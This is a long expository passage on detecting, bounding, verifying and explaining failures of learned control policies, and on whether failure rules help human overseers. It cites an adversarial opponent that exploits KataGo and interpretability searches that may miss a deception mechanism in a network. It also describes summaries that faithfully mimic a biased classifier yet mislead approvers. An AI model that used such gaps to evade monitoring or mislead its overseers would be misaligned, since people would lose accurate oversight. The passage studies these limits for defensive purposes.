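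Engineers can avoid relying on old rules by measuring failures again after each update. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to copy recorded movements, does this during training. From iteration 1,000, a separate simulator tests the current policy on the whole library of movements every 125 iterations and records where it first fails. Older counts lose 30 percent of their weight at each new test, so after four more tests a failure counts for about a quarter of its original value. The tests match the conditions of real use, because failures recorded during training come from a noisier policy in deliberately varied conditions. *BlinkMimic* produces a map of failures over time rather than a set of rules, but engineers could fit rules to fresh episodes on the same schedule.

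### A weakness that survived its repairs

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than people do. Researchers found a serious weakness that ordinary play had not revealed by training an opponent specifically to beat it. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), this opponent won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the opponent loses to amateurs. People can describe the weakness in one sentence: KataGo misjudges certain groups of stones that form a ring. They can also easily teach a beginner to defend against it.

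Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each against newly trained opponents:

- KataGo's developer had added positions showing the weakness to the training data. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent, but a retrained one won 92 percent of games.
- The researchers trained the program and its opponent in turn for nine rounds. A new opponent then won 81 percent of games, after less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defended program.
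- They built a new program with a different type of network. It lost 78 percent of games to an adapted opponent.

The defences made attacks harder. When the second program searched eight times as many positions per move, the same opponent won only 4 percent of games. But most of the effective attacks still used ring-shaped groups. People found the variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks' defence against one variant did not transfer smoothly to the next. One opponent also found an unrelated weakness in a defended version.

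The short description therefore remained useful after the program had learned to handle the recorded examples. If a program now succeeds on every old failure, engineers should still test it on new cases that fit the rule's wording before deleting the rule. For the delivery robot, these might be steep streets with different surfaces and differently packed loads. A robot rarely faces an opponent searching for its weaknesses, so these win rates do not predict how often it would fail in ordinary use.

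### Finding no failure in a surrogate

Engineers may search a surrogate for failures because it is faster to run or easier to read than the network. If they find a failure, they can replay the situation with the network to see whether it fails too, but they can't use replay to check a search that finds no failures.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers in this field often replace part of a network with a more readable proxy. Barez and colleagues argue that a mechanism missing from the proxy may still exist in the network, because two models can produce the same output by different computations. They also warn against drawing conclusions from partial coverage. If researchers have examined 30 percent of a network's computations and found no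 mechanism for deception, one could still exist in the other 70 percent.

The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the surrogate is to show a failure that exists. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the network has a certain kind of failure, and let q be the chance that the surrogate would show it if so. Assume that the surrogate never shows a failure the network lacks. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the network has the failure is

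p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a policy has a particular fault. If the surrogate shows such faults 90 percent of the time when they exist, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If it shows them only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 percent. The detection rate is probably low for rare failures, since a small tree tends to leave out the branches that would describe them. A fidelity score does not measure this rate, but engineers could estimate it by giving test policies known faults and counting how many the surrogate shows.

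Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state what they examined. For the delivery robot, others can check the claim that "the tree shows no failures on dry pavements with loads up to 20 kg", but the tree does not support the broader claim that "the robot has no failures on flat ground".

### Noticing that a rule is out of date

When a failure rule stops working, no error message appears. Barez and colleagues describe the same danger for interpretability tools and recommend tracking the tools' performance on live data. Engineers can monitor failure rules by watching for inputs unlike those in the fitting data and for a rising failure rate in episodes the rules did not flag.

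The simplest input check compares each reading with its range in the log. If the steepest street in the log was 12 degrees, a 15-degree street would trigger an alarm. The check would miss an unusual combination of ordinary readings, such as a steep street and a heavy load that never occurred together. More sensitive methods compare the network's internal activity with its activity in normal operation and flag outliers. An alarm means that there is little evidence for the rule in that situation, although the policy may still work well. Neither method can reliably detect wet leaves if the sensors do not distinguish them from dry pavement. A check on inputs alone cannot detect that a retrained policy now fails on familiar streets.

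The failure rate on unflagged trips can reveal both problems, whatever their cause. With the narrow rules, 1.2 percent of unflagged trips fail. If that rate doubled, 1,000 unflagged trips would produce about 24 failures instead of 12, which would be hard to attribute to chance, but 100 trips would produce only two or three instead of one, which would prove little. The engineers should also track the rate separately for each season and type of street, because a sharp rise on leafy streets might barely change the city-wide average.

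This check requires reliable records of how trips end. In the tray experiment, hovers became about 9 times rarer with learning, but hovers that the judge recognised became about 12 times rarer, so anyone who relied on the judge's records would have overestimated the improvement. If an operator takes over on every flagged trip, the records also won't show whether the robot would have failed, and the rule's precision could fall unnoticed. The engineers can keep measuring precision by running some of the flagged trips in simulation without an operator.

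Even with a perfect record, the company learns of a new kind of failure only after it has happened. Where a failure could injure someone, the company should act on the input check before failures accumulate. For example, it could send a van instead of the robot to streets outside the logged range until the engineers have tested the robot there.

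## How much testing does it take to confirm a rule?

The engineers have to decide how many test trips are enough before the company lets the robot onto a street outside the logged range. The number depends on what they want to confirm. A failure rule combines two claims: that the policy fails often in the flagged situations and that it rarely fails in the others.

A few runs can confirm the first claim. Suppose the engineers simulate 20 steep, heavy trips and the robot tips over on 16 of them. If its true failure rate on such trips were 60 percent, it would tip over 16 or more times in only about 5 percent of 20-trip tests. The engineers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 60 percent.

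The second claim takes far more testing, because it is about something that seldom happens. If the policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients and not yet seen a disastrous complication. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback note that the standard formula for confidence bounds does not work when there are no failures, but that exact bounds are easy to calculate.

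To show that the robot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged trips, the engineers need about 3,000 such trips without a failure. If they expect a few failures, they have to plan a longer test.

| Failures on unflagged trips | Trips needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Testers should choose the number of trips in advance, because if they extend the test after every failure until the bound looks good enough, their confidence is lower than 95 percent. A good policy can also fail a short test. If the robot's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000 trips, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trips without a failure.

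Kim's simulator could run 3,000 trials in under an hour and a half. The slow system that Jodat and colleagues tested would need more than nine days for the same number. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million clean runs, or about 26 years on the slower system.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the situations the policy will encounter. If the engineers send the robot down the same ten streets 300 times each, and the street largely determines whether it falls, they learn little more than they would from one run on each street.

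### Regions that look bad by chance

Suppose the engineers divide the robot's situations into 100 regions and run 30 trips in each. Unknown to them, the robot fails 10 percent of the time in every region. They should see about three failures per region, but the worst-looking region will typically have about eight, or 27 percent. If they write a rule about that region, they will report a weakness that does not exist. About four of the 100 regions will have no failures at all, and an engineer looking for safe conditions would pick those.

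A tree-learning algorithm chooses features and thresholds thousands of times, so the failure rates in its leaves are often too extreme.

The remedy is to test the chosen region on new runs. The region that had eight failures will have about three in 30 new trips, because those trips weren't used to choose it.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, measured how much this step matters. Their method, RF-ProVe, looks for boxes of inputs in which a network gives a specified output, such as a certain action. It labels 20,000 random inputs with the network, fits many shallow trees, and takes every leaf that contains only the specified output as a candidate. It then draws

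n = ln δ / ln R

fresh inputs from each candidate and rejects the box if any of them gives a different output. R is the share of the box that must give the specified output, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is about 1,380.

Without the fresh inputs, the network gave a different output in 3.54 percent of the space the boxes covered for a spacecraft-landing task, and in 3.43 percent for an aircraft joining a formation. With them, the error was 0.3 percent in both tasks. For the pole on a cart, the error fell only from 0.39 to 0.3 percent. However, RF-ProVe skips the fresh inputs for any leaf that already holds n training samples, even though it chose that leaf because those samples agreed.

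Even with fresh data, testing many regions makes it more likely that some bound is wrong. At 95 percent confidence, each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so several of 100 bounds may be wrong. A simple correction divides the accepted chance of error by the number of regions, k. For regions without failures, the bound then becomes ln(k/0.05)/n. With 100 regions this is 7.6/n instead of 3/n, so each region needs about two and a half times as many runs to reach the same bound. Engineers who use fresh data to test only one region, chosen beforehand, do not need the correction.

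The correction grows with the logarithm of k, so it stays small even for large numbers of regions. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, calculate that about 3,250 samples per region are enough for up to 10,000 regions at once, with 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of each region is as labelled. A single region would need about 1,380. But the total still grows with the number of regions, and 10,000 regions need 32.5 million samples. That is practical only because the network's output can be computed almost instantly, and nobody could run that many deliveries.

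### Leaves with their own fidelity estimates

Each leaf of an ordinary tree already contains an estimate of its fidelity to the network. If the network answered "yes" for 19 of the 20 training cases in a leaf, the estimate is 95 percent. This estimate tends to be too high, because the algorithm chose the leaf to fit those 20 cases. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) corrects it with held-out data and gives each leaf a probability interval.

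Their trees describe networks that answer yes or no. The calibration, called Venn-Abers, works as follows:

1. Train the network on two-thirds of the training data, and fit a tree to the network's answers.
2. Give each leaf a score, the share of its training cases for which the network answered "yes". Run the remaining third of the data, the calibration set, through both the tree and the network.
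3. Add the new case to the calibration set as if the network had answered "no". Fit a curve that converts scores into the observed share of "yes" answers and never falls as the score rises. Its value for the new case is p₀.
4. Repeat step 3 as if the network had answered "yes". This gives p₁.

The interval runs from p₀ to p₁. Suppose the curve groups the new case with 40 calibration cases, and the network output "yes" for 36 of them. Then p₀ is 36/41 and p₁ is 37/41, or about 0.88 to 0.90. With only four similar cases and three "yes" outputs, the interval would be 0.60 to 0.80. A wide interval therefore means that the estimate is based on few cases.

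In one example, the network predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One leaf of the tree predicts that molecules that do not dissolve easily in fat will not block the enzyme, with a fidelity between 0.961 and 1. Another leaf has an interval from 0.451 to 0.656, so the tree gives almost no information about the network's answers there.

Johansson and colleagues then tested the method on 25 public datasets with two possible answers each. They sorted the predictions into five groups by estimated fidelity and compared each group's estimate with its actual fidelity. The average gap was 6.4 percentage points without calibration and 1.8 with it. Without calibration, the trees' estimates were on average 6 points too high. The largest uncalibrated gap, on a sonar dataset, fell from 19.3 to 3.2 points. The gap grew slightly on three datasets where the uncalibrated estimates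 were already good. Calibration hardly changed the trees' actual fidelity, which stayed at about 88 percent.

For every dataset, the average fidelity fell within the average interval. This does not show that each leaf's interval was right, since errors in different leaves can cancel out. The mathematical guarantee also holds only on average over cases, and only if future cases resemble the calibration set. If all the calibration trips took place in summer, the guarantee does not cover trips on slippery autumn streets.

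These intervals describe agreement with the network, but engineers could calibrate a failure surrogate in the same way, using episode outcomes. Rare failures would make this difficult. A log of 2,000 episodes with 40 tip-overs would give the calibration set about 667 episodes and 13 tip-overs. If the curve grouped 600 of these episodes together and none had ended in a tip-over, the interval for the failure rate would run from 0 to 1/601, or 0.17 percent. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 0.5 percent. The interval measures how much one more case could change the estimate, so an overseer should not use its upper end as a 95 percent bound.

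### What an outside auditor can check

So far, the engineers could run the policy whenever they wanted, but a city council or an accident investigator may receive only a list of cases, with the network's decision and an explanation for each.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask how many cases such a person needs. One of their measures, consistency, is the chance that two random cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction. In a decision tree, the explanation is the path to a leaf, so the auditor compares cases from the same leaf. This requires at least two cases from each leaf. The paper proves that a sample of

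n ≥ K · (12/ε) · ln(3/ε)

keeps the mean squared error of the estimate below ε, where K is the number of different explanations. The cases must come at random from the situations in which people will use the explanations.

In an experiment with census data, the researchers used the same tree as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was 100 percent. With 64 leaves, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 90 percent only after 4,300 cases, because the estimation method counts leaves seen only once as zero. A short set of rules is therefore easier to check as well as to read.

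If every case gets a different explanation, no amount of data is enough to measure how consistent the explanations are. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one is 100 percent consistent and the other 50 percent.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study explanations that each pair a simple rule with the region around a case where the rule applies. A rule is acceptable if it disagrees with the network on less than a fraction γ of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the rules are unacceptable. The difficulty depends on λ, the fraction of all cases that fall in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, only about one of a million random cases will fall in that region, which is too few to judge its rule.

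They prove that for any method of auditing, there is some network and some set of box-shaped rules for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the auditor has no more than

n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases. Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the final estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem has several conditions:

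- The auditor sees only random cases with their decisions and explanations, and can neither choose the cases nor inspect the network.
- For any point, there is at least one feature whose exact value other cases have no chance of sharing, as with a precisely measured weight.
- Both tolerances are below 1/48, and γ is below 1/3.
- λ is smaller than ε₂², and therefore below about 1 in 2,300.

A matching result shows that auditing is possible when the regions are large enough. The delivery robot's narrow rules flag 1 percent of runs, so the impossibility result does not apply to them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that an auditor can check box-shaped rules on tabular data with few features.

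The problem is most severe for inputs with many features, such as images. In one example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, in d dimensions. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that is wrong on less than a sixth of its region covers at most a fraction 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

Engineers with a simulator avoid this limit because they can generate as many cases as they like inside a small region. An auditor checking narrow rules should therefore ask for access to the simulator or the network, since a longer list of past trips may not be enough.

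### Calculating regions from the network itself

With access to the weights, engineers can look for bad decisions without fitting a surrogate first. They state which outputs are unacceptable under which conditions, for example that a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The task is then to find

Γ = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y},

the set of all inputs x in the stated range X for which the network's output f(x) belongs to the unacceptable set Y.

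An exact method starts with the whole range and calculates which outputs are possible. If all are acceptable or all are unacceptable, it records the range as safe or unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the range in two and repeats the calculation on each half. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the problem is #P-hard, so nobody expects to find a method that is always fast.

Approximate methods accept an incomplete answer or a small error. ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs 3,500 random inputs from each box through the network. It labels the box safe if all the outputs are acceptable, labels it unsafe if none are, and splits it if they are mixed. For a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and estimated the safe share at 78.5 percent, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1 percent. For a robot-navigation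 network with 22 inputs and two layers of 64 units, ε-ProVe took about a minute.

The 2025 study compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, an exact method, and PREMAP, which guarantees that its boxes contain no wrong inputs.

| Task | Method | Boxes or other pieces | Share of the region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
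| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

A person can read a list of 15 boxes as a set of rules, but not a list of 4,929. The exact method could not handle the networks for the last two tasks. Even the best result for the formation task leaves out a tenth of the region, so an input outside the boxes may still lead to the output in question.

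ε-ProVe has a theoretical guarantee on how much of the safe region it finds, but the guarantee weakens quickly as inputs are added. It requires the smallest permitted box to fill more than a share 1 − R of the whole space, and the true safe region to consist of boxes at least three times as wide in every direction. With 22 inputs and R = 0.995, the smallest box would have to span 79 percent of the range of every input, so no box three times as wide could fit. The separate guarantee on errors inside the boxes still holds.

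That guarantee concerns the volume of each box, but a policy may spend most of its time in the small part of a box where its decisions are bad. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If 0.5 percent of decisions are unacceptable, an episode of 200 steps would contain one on average. Whether that decision caused an accident would depend on the physics, which these methods leave out. The methods also find only violations of written requirements.

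*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes methods that follow a policy over many steps, but these usually need a known or well-approximated model of the environment and slow down as episodes get longer. The survey lists policies with memory, transformers (the type of network behind language models) and rare failures over long episodes as open problems. The policy of a delivery robot that steers by camera is therefore well beyond the small networks for which researchers have calculated whole regions.

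Approximate regions can still be useful where one kind of error is acceptable. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses them to design a safety filter for a navigation policy. Some safe areas will count as unsafe, which is acceptable because the opposite mistake could cause a collision. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) enumerates regions where a learned safety certificate breaks its own conditions and uses them in training, which reduces the number of rounds of checking and retraining.

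### Finding, repairing and verifying

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, combine testing and proof in a loop:

1. Fuzzing, an automated search, runs the policy many times with a bias towards dangerous outcomes and collects the runs that fail.
2. Fault analysis finds the decision in each run that made safety impossible to guarantee. A car may stop at 17 red lights before the one decision that leads to a crash.
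3. A repair changes the policy as little as possible while ensuring that it no longer makes those decisions.
4. When the search finds no new faults, a verifier tries to prove that the policy is safe. If it finds an unsafe run instead, the loop returns to step 2.

The policies in this study are groups of 20 small trees trained to imitate neural networks. Repairing them is manageable because each decision depends on only one leaf per tree, whereas changing one weight in a network can affect its decisions everywhere. The repairs also prevented failures that the search had not found. In one transport task, the policy was unsafe from every tested starting state before repair and from 1.2 percent of them afterwards. A simpler repair that corrected only the recorded faults left it unsafe from 95.3 percent of them.

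The verifier proved 6 of the 21 reported policies safe. In 12 other cases, repair made the policy safer, but verification ran out of time or memory. Several of those policies had no unsafe starts among 10,000 new ones. By the rule of three, up to about 0.03 percent of starts could still be unsafe, even if the check of each start was perfect.

Fuzzing alone usually gave the same result as the full loop, but on one icy-road task it left a policy that was unsafe from 29.3 percent of the starting states. On that task, the full loop, which includes verification, found more faults and produced a policy that the verifier proved safe. Repair also lowered the share of runs that reached the goal, from 17.2 percent to 13.8 percent. In most other tasks, repair did not reduce the success rate.

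The loop is guaranteed to eventually produce a safe policy only if the number of states is finite, computing time is unlimited and a safe policy exists. Verification also requires a formal model of the environment. Fault analysis can be slow too. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) shows that the leading algorithm for deciding whether a state is safe can take exponential time, and offers a practical alternative.

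For neural policies, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents CureFuzz, a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar scenarios. After the researchers used its findings to repair the policies, the same fuzzer found 73 percent fewer faults. This suggests that the repairs worked, but the policies may not fail 73 percent less often in use, because a fuzzer searches for unusual and dangerous scenarios. To measure the change in use, engineers would have to run the original and repaired policies on randomly chosen episodes and count the failures.

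## Do rules about failures help the people who oversee a policy?

A rule can describe a policy's failures correctly and still be useless to an overseer who does not know what to do when it applies. To find out whether such rules help, researchers have to give them to some overseers, withhold them from others and compare the two groups' decisions. Asking people whether they like a rule is easier, but their answers can differ from how they act.

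In most of the relevant experiments, a participant sees a picture or text with a classifier's answer and decides whether to accept it. This resembles an operator's decision about whether to take over from a robot, except that the participant has plenty of time and a mistake does not affect the next case.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person sorted 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or bird photographs. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and the rest saw the answers plus a warning, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI performed poorly.

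The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. They told participants that it was 90 percent accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases. The table compares the overall accuracy of people who saw warnings with that of the other groups of participants. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

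| Task | Cases on which the AI was weak | Warnings compared with no AI | Warnings compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher | No significant difference |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Naming birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher | No significant difference |

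The last column matters most because it separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of having an AI at all. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. But each group had only about 25 people and the confidence intervals were about 16 points wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points.

The warnings clearly helped with the woodpeckers. The AI usually confused the two species, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse on them than people who worked alone. The warning undid this harm. With the satellite images, people working alone were right about 90 percent of the time. They noticed the AI's mistakes without help, so the warnings made little difference.

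In the review task, people did not use information that could have helped them a great deal. A review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who knows that the AI is right 20 percent of the time can be right 80 percent of the time by giving the opposite answer. A participant who followed the AI on unflagged reviews and contradicted it on flagged ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. Yet the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the flagged reviews, and every group's average score was below the AI's 73 percent. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants probably did not know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. An operator who learns that a robot fails on ice is in a similar position if they cannot drive it on ice either.

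People who saw the warnings got better with practice. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points with each review (roughly 18 points over the whole task) and 0.3 points with each bird (roughly 9 points). A short trial may therefore underestimate how much a rule can help someone who uses it every day.

In a questionnaire about the AI, participants who had seen warnings did not rate it as significantly more helpful or trustworthy, and were not significantly more willing to use it again. The questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect found for the woodpeckers.

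### Teaching rules before the work starts

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used an algorithm to find regions where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each region in words. Each description comes with a recommendation to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm looks for regions with a large gain,

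G = Σ (loss from the person's present habit − loss from following the recommendation),

where the sum covers the recorded cases in the region, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the delivery robot's operators already take over on icy streets, a rule about ice has no gain, however well it describes the failures. Fidelity, recall and precision cannot reflect this, because their formulas do not include what people already do.

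Participants learned the rules in a series of lessons called onboarding. In each lesson, they answered one example while seeing the AI's answer, then found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description of the region, the recommendation, and how accurate people and the AI were in that region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

One task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. People alone were right 72 percent of the time and the AI 78 percent. Onboarding raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2 percent compared with no onboarding. Onboarding had no effect in another task, which was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. People who saw the recommendations during that task but had no lessons became less accurate.

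The lessons include practice and feedback as well as rules, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement with traffic lights. The regions may also have been inaccurate. In a separate test, Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses and checked whether the algorithm could find these. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is no better than chance, the algorithm scored 0.02 on road photographs, 0.17 on exam questions and 0.07 on everyday pictures. Rules may therefore improve people's decisions even if they describe the true regions poorly, although the simulated regions differed from those in the lessons.

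Showing people examples and letting them work out the rule themselves is less reliable. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, only half of the participants could accurately describe the regions where the AI was weak or strong. That half performed significantly better than the rest.

Operators need new training when engineers change the policy, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending out new descriptions with every update. People may also have to judge whether an update improved the policy. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, designed a controlled study of this judgement because updates based on human feedback can fail to improve a policy or can make it worse.

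### Following a decision tree by hand

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, tested how well 50 participants understood a decision tree that imitates a network playing Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The tree is an action surrogate and does not predict whether a ghost will catch the player.

Each participant received the feature values for four game situations, traced each situation through the tree and named the action at the end. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded the time taken, the share of correct answers and the ratings, but present them only in charts, without stating an overall accuracy or an average rating. They conclude that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". But the experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the tree improved either.

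Participants also needed very little understanding of the game to answer the questions correctly, because they could compare the feature values with the tree's thresholds. The features are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen. In one question, feature 2 was 6,187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6,892.513.

It is unclear which tree the participants used. The tree printed in *ReShap* first tests feature 13, which does not appear in the questions. The questions do fit a tree from Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier version of the work with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. That tree tests features 12, 4 and 2 in turn, and the values above lead to action 7. The researchers fitted it to only 36 situations, but they fitted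 the newer trees to every situation the network encountered in the recorded games. If the participants used the older tree, their answers are weak evidence about the newer one.

Even someone who predicted every action of such a tree could badly misjudge the network. For one network that lands a simulated spacecraft, the researchers' tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of states but earned only 46 percent of the network's reward. Another surrogate, a set of weighted sums, agreed in 73 percent of states and earned 198 percent of the network's reward. To learn whether a tree helps an overseer, researchers would have to ask people who have seen the tree when the network will fail, and compare their answers with those of people who haven't.

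### A faithful summary of a model that experts reject

Before approving a policy for release, an overseer has to decide whether to trust it at all. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this kind of decision with a classifier that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Their participants were law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. They had agreed beforehand that such a classifier should use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. The researchers deliberately built one that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

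In the main study, 41 students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the classifier | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
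| Summary | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the last summary were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its actual rules. The groups had only about ten people each, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. But if the percentages mean that 8 of 9 students trusted it after seeing the summary and 1 of 11 after seeing the rules, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand trials. The researchers had warned everyone that the summaries showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did not prevent the effect.

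Nearly perfect fidelity did not protect the students, and Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that perfect fidelity would not have either. They call a summary misleading if it leads someone to a different decision about trusting the model than full knowledge of the model would. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model answers "yes" if x₂ ≥ 0, but the summary gives the condition as x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every case, so fidelity is 100 percent. But someone who accepts the use of x₁ and objects to x₂ will approve a model they would reject if they knew how it worked. The driverless van's two rules, about speed and stopping distance, were tied in the same way.

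This experiment shows that approval can depend on which of several almost equally faithful summaries a person sees, which is a reason to show an approver more than one. It does not show that a faithful summary would make an overseer miss a robot's failures. The experiment concerned a bail classifier rather than a policy that controls a machine, and the students objected to the information the classifier used but were not asked to predict its errors.

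Letting people ask questions might help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same classifier, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. That is close to the rate among students who saw the real rules, but six people are too few to show that the tool made the difference.

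### Relaxing on unflagged trips and ignoring warnings

An operator with a failure rule may stop watching the trips that the rule does not flag. Cabrera and colleagues report that people who were warned about groups of cases the AI handled poorly tended to rely on it more for the remaining cases. The evidence is weak, because these people were significantly more accurate on the remaining cases only when compared with people who had no AI. Relying on the AI was also the right choice for those cases, since it was correct on 95 percent of them. None of these experiments tested what happens when many failures lie outside the flagged groups.

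A simple calculation shows when this tendency would do harm. Let r be the rule's recall, h the share of flagged failures that the operator prevents, and u the share of unflagged failures that the operator prevents. If the operator would prevent a share c of all failures without the rule, then the rule reduces failures only if

u > (c − rh) / (1 − r).

Suppose that a delivery robot's operator prevents 70 percent of failures without rules and 95 percent of those that a rule flags. The narrow rules from the earlier example have a recall of 40 percent, so the operator must still prevent at least 53 percent of the unflagged failures, or the company would be better off without the rules. With the broad rules, which have a recall of 80 percent, the operator would prevent more failures than without rules, even if they watched no unflagged trips.

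The opposite error is to ignore a rule after too many false alarms. Cabrera and colleagues give this risk as a reason to keep warnings few, citing a pharmacy journal article on alert fatigue, but their experiment did not test whether false alarms led people to ignore warnings. In the experiment, the AI was wrong in 7 of the 10 cases that carried a warning. Failure rules for a good policy would usually have much lower precision, because its failures are rare.

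Mozannar and colleagues found that people answered exam questions less accurately when they saw recommendations without lessons. But these people may have followed bad recommendations rather than ignored good ones, so the result is not clear evidence of alarm fatigue either.

If operators start to ignore warnings, a rule with high recall can lose its advantage. The broad rules for the delivery robot flag 160 of the 200 failures. An operator who ignores half of these warnings at random responds to 80 failures, which is no more than the narrow rules flag.

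To measure both errors, researchers could have people supervise simulated robots over many shifts. Some operators would get no rule, and others would get rules that differ in recall and precision. The researchers would count how many failures each group prevents and how many good runs it interrupts. The trial would be expensive if failures were as rare as in real use. At a failure rate of 2 percent, an operator who supervises 400 trips would encounter only about eight failures. Using an AI that is wrong in a quarter of cases would make the experiment much shorter, but it would also give people more reason to stay alert than they would have in real use.

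### What the EU's AI Act requires

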